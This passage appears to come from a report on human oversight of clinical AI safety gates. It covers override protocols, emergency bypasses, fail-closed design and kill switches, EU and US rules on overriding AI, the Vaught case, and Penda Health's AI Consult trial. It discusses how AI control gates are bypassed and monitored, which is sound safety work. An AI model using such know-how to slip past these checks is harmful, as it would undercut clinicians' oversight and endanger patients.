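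Some doctors and pharmacists objected to particular drugs, especially blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. In May, the office's memo proposed asking everyone who requests one of three such drugs about signs of bleeding or stroke, new painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. This trigger is better than "clinical complexity" because anyone can check whether the AI followed it. The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and by July the state had removed a drug of that type.

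A harder problem is that the physician may not see all the relevant information. The pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it doesn't reliably include kidney tests, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. The memo acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the program treats, but recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or accept a free video appointment, because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor. Escalation adds a physician's judgment, but if a laboratory result is missing, the physician still has to order the test or find the record before deciding.

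Physicians will see fewer cases as the program advances. After the first 1,250 patients, they have to check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in that phase. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The AI would still have to escalate difficult cases in the last phase. But if it misclassified a difficult case as simple, a physician would probably see it only if the patient or pharmacist asked, or if it was included in the monthly sample after the patient already had the drug.

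## Writing the override protocol, including for emergencies

Some patients cannot wait for a review, so a hospital needs written rules on when a clinician may override the gate. Staff use "override" for three different acts, and a rule strict enough for one would make another unworkable.

### Who may override what

A clinician may release an AI action that the gate blocked. This is the riskiest of the three acts because it removes the last check on the AI's plan. Only someone who could order the same action without the AI should be able to release it. For example, a pharmacist who may adjust doses under hospital policy can release a dose change, but a clerk or the AI agent cannot. The record should include the proposal, the rule that blocked it, the evidence the person relied on and the person's name.

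A clinician may also reject an AI action that the gate approved. Anyone who would have to sign or carry out the action, including the bedside nurse, should be able to refuse it with one click. A refusal can leave the patient without needed care, so the record must name the person now responsible for that care. For example, if a nurse rejects a lower dose because the agent used the wrong weight, that person has to set the right dose.

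The third act is dismissing an AI warning about one's own decision. Anyone authorized to place an order can dismiss a soft stop on it, because the decision is already theirs to make. This happens far more often than the other two, so the software should write most of the record itself. It should save the exact text of the warning, because a reviewer needs to know what the clinician saw and a language model may word the same warning differently next time.

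The table suggests terms for each act. They are a starting point for a hospital's own committee and not a tested protocol.

| | Releasing a blocked AI action | Rejecting an approved AI action | Dismissing a warning about one's own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Code and one sentence | Code | Code for severe warnings only |
| Second sign-off | For high-risk drugs and irreversible actions | None | For hard stops only |
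| Scope | One action | One action | One order for one patient |
| Expiry | One hour, or sooner if the record changes | When the agent has new data | When the order or a relevant result changes |
| Notice to | The clinician responsible for the patient | Whoever must now solve the problem | A pharmacist, for severe warnings |
| Later review | Every case | A sample | A sample, with more of the severe ones |

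### Second signatures, scope and notice

A second signature helps only if the second person checks the case independently. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, analyzed 583 error reports from Pennsylvania where someone had overridden a safety feature. Seventy involved alerts in order-entry software, and in 13 of those the prescriber and the pharmacist had both overridden the same type of alert. Error reports leave out the cases where the pharmacist caught the mistake, so they can't show how often a second check fails. But a hospital can make failure less likely by having the second person work out the dose before seeing the first person's answer.

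An override should cover as little as possible. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received an antibiotic related to penicillin in the emergency department and a second dose on a ward. Staff took both doses from the drug cabinet before a pharmacist had reviewed the order. When the pharmacist reviewed it, the record showed a penicillin allergy. Urgency might have justified the first dose, but there was probably time to check before the second. If an override covers only a single dose, the next dose has to pass the gate.

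Clinicians may ask to switch off an annoying rule for a whole shift. That changes the gate for every patient they see, so the request should go to the person who owns the rule. Wu and colleagues propose a formal process for such changes. When staff override a rule more often than a set limit, the hospital tests a new threshold in shadow mode, and clinicians review the results before the new threshold goes live.

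The protocol has to notify the person overriding as well as the people affected. In one of Grissinger's cases, a pharmacist noticed that a patient had orders for two long-acting opioids, which was unusual, and put one on hold. The patient was in pain, and a nurse took the held drug from the cabinet and gave it, although the pharmacy was open. The pharmacists later found that the patient normally took the short-acting form. A better bypass screen would have shown the nurse that a pharmacist was already looking into the order and how to reach them.

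### What to ask for as a reason

Recorded reasons for overrides help a hospital work out later whether its gate or its staff need attention. But entering them takes time, and people in a hurry enter whatever closes the prompt. Poly and colleagues collected reasons from studies of medication alerts, including "physician aware" and "provider approved", which show only that somebody wanted the drug. In some studies, clinicians chose "other" and typed nothing.

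An uninformative override reason can mislead the next reader. Grissinger describes a nurse who took a telephone order for potassium and entered "provider approved" when overriding an alert. The pharmacist then verified the order without asking whether the patient should be on two potassium orders. In another case, a doctor overrode a heparin allergy alert, noting that it was "not a true allergy", and gave a related drug. By the next morning, the patient's platelets, which help blood clot, had fallen dangerously low.

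At the health system with 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, spending ten seconds typing a reason for each would take clinicians about 148 hours a month, twice the total time they spent on the alerts. Asking for a reason only on the most serious 5% would take about seven hours. Grissinger also recommends asking only when an alert is severe, because asking every time could add to alert fatigue.

A short list of choices works best if each one leads to a different response:

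- "The warning is wrong" sends the case to the rule's owner.
- "The warning is right, but this patient needs the treatment" means that the gate worked and the clinician made a judgment.
- "There was no time to wait" points to a slow escalation route.
- "I will monitor" opens an order for the blood test, already filled in.

The last choice is there because clinicians who promise to monitor a patient often don't, and an order for the test is easier to check than a promise. Free text is worth requiring when someone releases a blocked AI action, because such cases should be rare and a code can't explain why a person trusted the agent over the gate. The hospital can audit these reasons only if the software stores them.

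### When the patient cannot wait

A clinician must be able to act without approval when getting an answer would take longer than the patient can safely wait. In that case, the clinician acts first and a colleague reviews the decision afterwards. The warfarin pop-up did not allow this for patients who urgently needed warfarin.

T includes both the time in the queue and the review itself. In the earlier example with 12 cases an hour and two reviewers, an answer takes just under 5 minutes on average, most of it review time. Under the same queueing assumptions, about 12% of answers take longer than 10 minutes, so a patient who can safely wait only 10 minutes may still need a bypass. It takes about 21 minutes for 99% of answers to arrive.

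A hospital should therefore set T to the time within which nearly every case gets an answer, rather than the average, and work it out separately for nights. With these two reviewers, any patient who could come to harm within 21 minutes needs a bypass, unless urgent cases go to the front of the queue.

Nobody will do this calculation while a patient is collapsing, so the hospital has to do it in advance and list the drugs and situations that qualify for an override. ISMP's guidance on automated dispensing cabinets, the computer-controlled drug cupboards on hospital wards, offers a model. A nurse can normally take out a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but an override function releases some drugs without that review. ISMP recommends limiting this function to drugs that patients need in an emergency, such as antidotes, life-sustaining drugs and treatments for acute pain or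 severe vomiting.

ISMP wants standing protocols that let qualified staff give antidotes and other rescue drugs without waiting for a prescriber. It has received reports of deaths and serious harm after delays, including delays in giving epinephrine for severe allergic reactions.

The rule for T and d does not show whether the gate is right. A tenfold overdose is as dangerous in an emergency as at any other time. The bypass should therefore remove the wait but leave the warning on the screen.

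### A blocked drug during a resuscitation

Suppose a patient on a ward goes into cardiac arrest. Teams usually repeat epinephrine every three to five minutes during an arrest, but when the team leader orders the third dose, the gate blocks it as a duplicate. The dose is due now, and approval might take several minutes. The times and limits below are invented.

1. The screen shows one line, "Duplicate: 1 mg given 4 minutes ago", and a button marked "Give now". The leader can see at once that the repeat is intended and presses the button.
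2. The nurse reads the drug and dose aloud and gives it. The software records the person, the time, the warning and the drug, and asks for nothing else.
3. The bypass now covers a fixed list of resuscitation drugs for this patient. It ends when the leader closes the event or after 60 minutes. Duplicate warnings stay off during that time, but a dose far outside the normal range still brings up a warning, which the leader can pass once a second person has confirmed the dose.
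4. The duty pharmacist gets a message straight away. The pharmacist can phone the team with a concern but cannot stop the drug.
5. Before the end of the shift, the leader confirms the orders and picks a reason. The next day a pharmacist reviews the case, finds that the duplicate rule should not apply during a cardiac arrest, and tells the rule's owner.

An AI agent should have no emergency bypass of its own. If the gate blocks an agent's proposed order and the order is urgent, a clinician can place it in their own name. People make typing mistakes under pressure, but the software can reduce that risk by copying the proposed drug and dose into a new order, which the clinician reads and confirms.

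A bypass also has to be easy to find. Since 2019, ISMP has recommended that staff type at least the first five letters of a drug's name when they search a cabinet, which reduces the chance of picking a drug with a similar name, according to ECRI's *ISMP Issues Call to Action to Prevent Errors with Automated Dispensing Cabinets*. But ISMP's *Standardization and Smarter Logic Needed to Prevent Drug Name Selection Errors* says that staff who forget this may fail to find an emergency drug, and suggests pinning those drugs to the top of the screen.

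### How emergency routes become everyday ones

Hospitals have years of experience with emergency bypasses in non-AI systems. People tend to use these bypasses when there is no emergency, and often nobody checks whether there was one.

Dispensing cabinets accounted for 449 of Grissinger's 583 reports. Less than a quarter of the reports came from intensive care units and emergency departments combined, which suggests that staff were not mostly overriding to save lives. The most common cabinet error was taking out a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient. In one case, a nurse misread a comment about warfarin as a 2 mg dose, and the pharmacy discovered the mistake from the next day's override report.

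More than three quarters of the 583 reported errors reached a patient, but only two caused harm. In rare cases, such an error can still be fatal. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught over a patient's death after an error that began with a cabinet override.

Error reports can't show what share of overrides were unnecessary, but other studies suggest many were. AHRQ PSNet summarizes a study from a pediatric emergency department where overrides were often avoidable and not urgent. Grissinger cites a review of 470 cabinet overrides in which 11.7% departed from the written order, mostly without proper documentation.

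According to ISMP, practitioners lose their sense of the risk and come to see the override as a routine step, and some assume that a drug's place on the override list is reason enough to override. ISMP therefore requires an order or a protocol before anyone removes a drug from the cabinet, and a review of overrides afterwards. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, also requires them to check whether overrides were appropriate, according to Drug Topics' *Toolkit to Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides*. Said, Joosub and colleagues point out in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that no national standard defines an acceptable override rate.

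Health records have a similar function, often called "break the glass", which lets a clinician open a restricted record in an emergency. In Australia's national system, My Health Record, the law allows this when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The law also allows it for serious threats to public health. Access then lasts up to five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record emergency access function*. Most emergencies end well before that, so a safety gate should not copy the time limit.

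Staff used the function rarely and mostly wrongly. The country's national auditor, ANAO, counted 205 uses in March 2019, about 0.1% of all access to the system. The patient had set a restriction to override in only 8.2% of uses. In the rest, staff used emergency access to open records that were already open to them. The agency that runs the system asked for an explanation each time, but some organizations never replied. Some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, and nobody had reported these to the privacy regulator.

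That regulator later surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had used the function in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that 65% of respondents believed they had not used it. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 with a written policy on keeping records of emergency access, almost half kept no such records. A written protocol has little effect unless someone is assigned to review the log.

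In Norway, by contrast, staff used the bypass routinely. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. Roughly 45% of all users did so. When that many people need an exception, the ordinary permissions probably don't fit the work, and disciplining individuals wouldn't address the cause. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* similarly advises hospitals to drop blanket extra barriers around the records of employees who are also patients, and to keep them for employees who ask. For a safety gate, the equivalent is to remove needless blocks before making the bypass harder to use.

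### Dose limits that people can go around

Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, hold a library of drugs with minimum and maximum doses that the hospital chooses. Each limit can be a soft or a hard stop. This suits a safety gate well because the same drug can have a soft limit for unusual doses and a hard limit for doses that are almost certainly mistakes.

Limits work only for the methods of entering a dose that they cover. Grissinger describes a pharmacist who typed a patient's weight into the dose field of an order for heparin, a blood thinner. This made the order 74 units per kilogram an hour instead of 13, and the pharmacist overrode a dose warning. Another alert appeared when the nurse tried to load the order into the pump automatically. The nurse then programmed the pump by hand, and the patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962.

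Before launching a gate, a hospital should list every other way to get the same action done, such as a paper order, a phone call or a different screen. Blocking all of them would be dangerous because staff need some during an outage, but the hospital can log their use and compare it with the gate's blocks. If a manual order for the same drug follows a block within minutes, someone has probably bypassed the gate, and the official override rate won't include it.

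### When the gate itself breaks down

ClinGuard fails closed, meaning it lets no action through if it can't confirm which version of a rule applies, reach the part of the system that authorizes actions, or write to its audit log. The alternative is to fail open and let everything through unchecked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failing closed may make care depend on the gate staying online, and that hospitals need contingency plans.

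In the invented hospital with 1,000 AI proposals in a ten-hour day, a two-hour outage would affect 200 proposals, four of them harmful. If the gate fails open, all four go ahead, whereas the better of the two settings would have stopped about three. If it fails closed, it stops all four, along with 196 good proposals. Checking all 200 by hand at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours of work.

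For an AI agent's proposals, failing closed is still the better choice if staff can do the urgent part of the work themselves. They can't if the hospital has cut the jobs of the people who used to do that work. Failing closed should prevent anything new from starting, but it should never stop a treatment that is already running.

If the gate fails after an agent has cancelled an old dose but before it has ordered the new one, the patient gets no drug. The software should carry out both steps of a two-step action or neither, and page someone when it can't. ClinGuard is designed to reverse an unfinished action where possible.

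When the gate fails, clinicians' own orders should usually still go through, because stopping all prescribing would quickly hurt someone. The screen must then show clearly that the gate is not checking orders. If Penda's AI Consult failed silently, for example, a clinician could take the absence of a red pop-up as approval. A few hard stops, such as the one on daily methotrexate, can keep blocking orders if the delay is safe and a person can lift the block.

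The manual fallback needs five things:

- a person on every shift with the authority to declare an outage and to end it;
- a list of the agent's unfinished jobs, saved every few minutes somewhere that staff can open when the main system is down;
- a named role to take over each kind of job, and an order of priority, since nobody will have time for all of them;
- a way to reach urgent drugs, such as the "critical override" on dispensing cabinets, which *Safe Medication Practices* (2007) advises hospitals to restrict or eliminate except during downtime;
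- a catch-up check, in which the restored gate screens the orders that clinicians placed during the outage and a pharmacist looks at those it flags.

The agent should also draft its waiting proposals again from the current record, because staff may have changed the patient's treatment in the meantime.

The same plan also applies when a hospital turns an agent off on purpose. In bench tests, ClinGuard's kill switch took about a tenth of a millisecond to act. Staff will need much longer to take over, so the hospital should warn them before a planned shutdown and measure how long the handover takes.

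## Who answers for an override

When a clinician overrides a gate and the patient is harmed, the employer, a licensing board and a court may each have to decide who was at fault. Rules written for AI give them little help. European and US rules now call for a person to be able to disagree with an AI, but they rarely protect the person who does, so most cases are still decided under older negligence and employment law.

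### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
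- stop the system in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the power to override to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". If a hospital assigns oversight to its pharmacists, a nurse who receives the AI's warning at the bedside might have no power to override it. The article also doesn't cover what an employer may do to someone who overrides a warning.

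The duty on automation bias is weak. The article requires effective oversight but sets no test for it, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. It requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely by biometrics, such as their faces, so a hospital that wants a second signature for a dangerous drug has to write that rule itself.

The words "in a safe state" matter for AI agents because stopping one halfway through a dose change could leave the patient without the drug.

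### What US regulators and accreditors ask for

The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, issued guidance in January 2026 on which decision support software counts as a device. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. The FDA therefore recommends telling clinicians what data the software used, how its developers tested it, and what information about the patient is missing.

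Software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. The FDA also reasons that automation bias increases under time pressure, according to Innolitics' transcript of the document, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). With this bias, people may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no warning appeared.

The guidance leaves many older medication alerts outside device regulation, including warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Sepsis alarms are devices, and so is software that warns of deterioration from hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "time critical", so the boundary between the two groups is unclear. In the earlier example, a pharmacist had two hours to settle a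 kidney patient's dose, and the guidance doesn't make clear whether that decision is time critical.

The guidance is not legally binding, and it concerns the software's status rather than the clinician's liability. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, say the FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated AI with no physician in the loop. Adding a physician's signature may therefore reduce the FDA's scrutiny of a product and increase the physician's accountability.

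The main US document for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. It recommends that they put someone in charge of AI, monitor each tool after launch, train its users and report safety events confidentially. It warns that overreliance could weaken human judgment, but it doesn't set out who may override an AI or how to treat staff who do.

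The guidance is voluntary. So is the certification that the Joint Commission launched in June 2026, which covers organizations and does not validate individual AI products, according to 24x7. But Palmieri and colleagues expect the guidance to affect lawsuits, because courts consider advice from reputable bodies when they decide what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could cite it to argue that checking the AI was the hospital's job. That argument could hurt small hospitals. Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of these may be unable to afford the monitoring.

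### Nurses who need permission

Some nurses report that they cannot override an AI on their own. In 2023, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center told the *Wall Street Journal* about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia. She was sure the alert was wrong because the leukemia explained the patient's abnormal blood count. She could override it only with a doctor's approval, and said she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the patient did not have sepsis.

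The same article reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by their union, National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against a patient's interests. Of those, 17% could override it, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue and the survey covers only the nurses' side, so it can't show how common the problem is across hospitals.

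Requiring permission to override an AI is sometimes reasonable. A nurse who thinks an AI's dose is too low should not give more without approval. But declining an unnecessary blood test is a different kind of decision, and a hospital that requires a doctor's approval for both will teach nurses that obeying the AI is easier.

### What California passed and what it vetoed

California came close to protecting clinicians who override an AI. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill (AB 2575), described the problem in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* as a "double bind" in which staff are blamed for following a wrong output and risk retaliation for overriding it.

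An analysis from the California Legislature describes three main protections. Workers who provide direct patient care could override an AI's output when their judgment, the standard of care or the law called for it. Employers could not punish them solely for overriding an output or solely for relying on one. If a patient sued a company or hospital over a harmful output, it could not argue in its defense that a clinician should have overridden the output.

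That last protection matters most when a gate depends on a signature. National Nurses United (2026) argued that having a human in the loop should not, by itself, shield the organizations that build and deploy an AI. Without such a rule, everyone who designed a long queue can blame the pharmacist who signs a bad draft at the end of it.

Hospitals objected that the bill would protect bad decisions. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* page describes it as barring action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the protection, since an amendment kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). But the word "solely" would have caused disputes. If a nurse's only mistake was a careless override, she and her employer would disagree about whether she was being punished for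 the override or for the carelessness.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that complaints of retaliation would have forced the state's Labor Commissioner to rule on clinical standards outside that office's expertise. He did not discuss the limit on blaming clinicians who failed to override in his veto message.

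He signed AB 1979, a narrower bill, on the same day. It requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed professionals can still use their own judgment when an AI informs care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A policy that forbade nurses to question an AI would be hard to reconcile with this law. But the law lacks AB 2575's specific ban on retaliation, so a nurse whose employer punished her for an override would have to rely on older employment law.

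Other proposals go further. The federal Right to Override Act, introduced in October 2025 but not enacted, would require employers to allow timely overrides and ban retaliation for appropriate ones, according to congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* (2025). In Illinois, a bill filed in February 2026 would give nurses access to the data and main factors behind an AI's recommendation, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) page. Clinicians need this kind of information to judge when to override.

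### The Vaught case

The best-known prosecution after an override involved no AI. On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was anxious while waiting for a scan, so a doctor ordered the sedative midazolam, sold as Versed. The nurse RaDonda Vaught typed "VE" into a dispensing cabinet, but the search didn't find the order because the cabinet listed it under the drug's generic name.

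Vaught switched to the override function, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected it and left. Murphey stopped breathing, and she died the next day.

The override made the wrong drug available. A pharmacist had already approved the midazolam order, so Vaught could have found the right drug without an override by typing its generic name. Several later checks also failed. Vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid, while midazolam comes as a liquid, and the vial's cap warned of a paralyzing agent. The imaging area had no barcode scanner to compare the drug with the order, and nobody monitored Murphey's breathing after the injection.

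Prosecutors argued that Vaught had disregarded one warning after another, and that any careful nurse would have read the label. In March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced Vaught, who had already lost her nursing license, to three years' probation.

Vaught's defenders blamed the hospital as well. Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day because a new record system was causing delays at the cabinets. She also said Murphey's care had involved at least 20 cabinet overrides in three days, Kaiser Health News reported. The hospital did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and it faced no criminal charge. The American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting mistakes would discourage nurses from reporting them.

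Both accounts fit the facts. Vaught missed warnings that had nothing to do with the cabinet, and she admitted her mistake. But when staff need an override for routine supplies, the override screen stops working as a warning. The case against her rested on everything she missed after the override, so the verdict doesn't make overriding a crime. Nurses elsewhere could still reasonably conclude that if an override goes wrong, the person who made it may answer for it alone.

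### How mock jurors judge disagreement with an AI

Experiments suggest that jurors judge a doctor more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 US adults read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Within each case, the radiologist's mistake stayed the same and only the information about AI changed.

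| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

A correct AI finding thus raised the share who blamed the radiologist by 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. Agreeing with the AI did little to protect the radiologist from blame. Some participants also learned how often the AI's alarms were false. This cut the share who blamed a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI from 73% to about 49% in the brain bleed case, but by much less in the lung cancer case.

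In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and so giving standard care, did not similarly reduce blame.

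Unlike real jurors, these participants read short summaries alone, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with one another. The radiology study also left out the opposite mistake, in which a doctor follows a false alarm and the patient is harmed by unnecessary treatment. It therefore can't show whether following a wrong warning is safer in court, though a clinician who hears the results may well assume it is.

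### Why fear makes people obey wrong warnings

As an invented example, suppose that following a warning takes a nurse five minutes, and that overriding a correct one costs her a year's pay, or about 2,000 hours of work. Considering only her own interests, she should follow the warnings if at least one in 24,000 is correct, so she could have good reason to obey a gate that is almost always wrong.

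This calculation leaves out the patient, who may get a needless blood test or wait for a drug. In the warfarin trial, the hard stop delayed or prevented treatment for four patients, which the researchers discovered only through their monthly checks. Harm from obeying a gate is often hard to trace, while the record of an override shows who made it and when. Fear of blame can therefore lower the override rate without making anyone safer.

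### Why hospitals should keep override records anyway

The software usually logs both the warning and the click that dismissed it, though clinicians may want fewer records because a patient's lawyer can use them. If the record has no room for the clinician's reason, a court sees that someone dismissed a correct warning but not why.

The gate's error record can also help defend a clinician who overrode a warning, but only if the hospital has measured its false alarms. If the record shows that 90 of every 100 similar warnings were false, a jury can judge the override by what the clinician knew at the time. The radiology experiment suggests that such figures can sometimes change jurors' minds.

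Override records also show when an exception has become routine. If Vaught's figure is right, 20 overrides for one patient in three days should have prompted someone at Vanderbilt to ask why the cabinets were not working as intended.

A hospital can reduce the fear by keeping the study of overrides separate from discipline. The team that looks for faults in the gate rarely needs clinicians' names, and the Right to Override Act would limit the sharing of override data that identifies them. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest sending de-identified reports of AI incidents to a Patient Safety Organization, which collects such reports confidentially under federal law. That confidentiality does not cover the patient's chart, so both sides in a lawsuit can read any reason a clinician enters there.

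The hospital's written policy should also say that clinicians will not be disciplined for a reasoned override merely because it proved wrong, and that following the AI does not excuse care that a competent clinician would have known was unsafe. If the policy contained only the first rule, staff would still not be accountable for accepting bad advice without checking it.

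## Training clinicians in what the gate's verdicts mean

A policy that protects reasoned overrides does little for clinicians who don't know what a warning means or how often it is right. The most detailed account of teaching them comes from Penda Health. In the first month of its 2025 study, clinicians who could see AI Consult's red warnings resolved barely more of the flagged problems than colleagues who couldn't see them. After Penda began coaching the clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell by about half.

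### How Penda tested the tool

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who complete three years of study and a one-year internship and then treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to these 57 clinicians with visits to the 49 who did not have the tool. AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the comparison group, so Penda knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen.

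The tool used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check the record each time the clinician left one of five fields: main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. Penda had first considered checking only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The verdict appears as a green tick, an optional yellow bell or a red pop-up. An early version showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green tick to tell them they could move on.

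### Faults to fix before training anyone

In early tests, AI Consult showed too many red warnings about details missing from the patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked. Penda kept red warnings for serious gaps, such as missing vital signs, and relaxed the others. Before launch, engineers also fixed a loop that made pop-ups repeat.

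Other faults appeared only in live use. The tool asked for children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely measure, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). It also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda discovered this by sending staff to watch visits, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Training can't make up for faults like these. If the instructions in warnings are often wrong in the first weeks, clinicians learn this, and a trainer later has to persuade them that the warnings have changed.

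During that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red warnings that advised reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because at that point red warnings did not appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgments. Before training starts, a hospital should check that every warning appears on the computers its staff use and that the log records it, because without that check it can't fairly blame anyone for ignoring a warning.

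### A month of warnings that changed little

Clinicians received training before the launch, but during February Penda did little more to encourage them to use the tool. It tracked their response through the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last verdict was still red in at least one category. When a clinician changes the plan, AI Consult checks it again and will probably return yellow or green if the change fixed the problem. A visit left in red therefore means the clinician did not see the warning, did not read it, or read it and disagreed.

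At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the warnings had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red warnings and found most of them good. OpenAI reports that clinicians often ignored them because they did not know how important a red warning was, which the initial training should have taught them. Some clinicians also wrote up their visits late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

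In March, Penda began a more active program:

- A respected colleague at each clinic, called a peer champion, showed others how to use the tool and gave weekly feedback.
- In teaching sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning.
- Coaches asked clinicians to write up each visit as it happened, so that a warning could arrive before the patient moved on.
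- Each clinician with the tool received a personal left-in-red rate and a ranking against colleagues, by tenths of the group. Many had not expected their result.
- Managers publicly recognized the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Errors also fell, according to a panel of 108 physicians who rated a random sample of visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

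| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction after active coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

### How much of the gain came from coaching

Penda did not randomly assign the coaching, and it was repairing the software during the first month. The larger effect from March onward could therefore come from faster, better warnings as well as from better-prepared clinicians. The table also makes the difference between the two periods look more certain than it is. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, a gap as large as the one for treatment errors would arise about 7% of the time even if the true effect had not changed. Errors in the choice of tests did not improve further.

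The left-in-red rate is clearer evidence that clinicians changed their behavior, but they could sometimes clear a red warning just by adding a sentence to the notes. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 in the comparison group. The physician raters saw only the record, so fuller notes could have looked like better care. However, the raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group, and better note-taking alone is unlikely to explain that.

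Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the comparison group it stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians with AI Consult had learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared, but these clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red verdict.

Coaching did not work equally well for everyone. Among the tenth of clinicians who left the fewest visits in red, that share fell from 20% or less to zero. The tenth who left the most began leaving more in red again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they were generally disengaged. A ranking motivates people who care about their rank, so a hospital probably needs to talk to the others individually.

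Some of those conversations may be about confidence. Clinicians had to open the earlier version of AI Consult themselves, and *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that some skipped it because they felt sure of their own judgment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that use of that version also differed between clinics, at 41% of visits in one and 81% in another by September 2024.

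The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. On the study's figures, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, so clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes per treatment error prevented, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time. Most of the extra time went into visits where the tool ran many checks. A clinic that introduces such a gate without allowing for longer visits gives its staff a good reason to click past the warnings.

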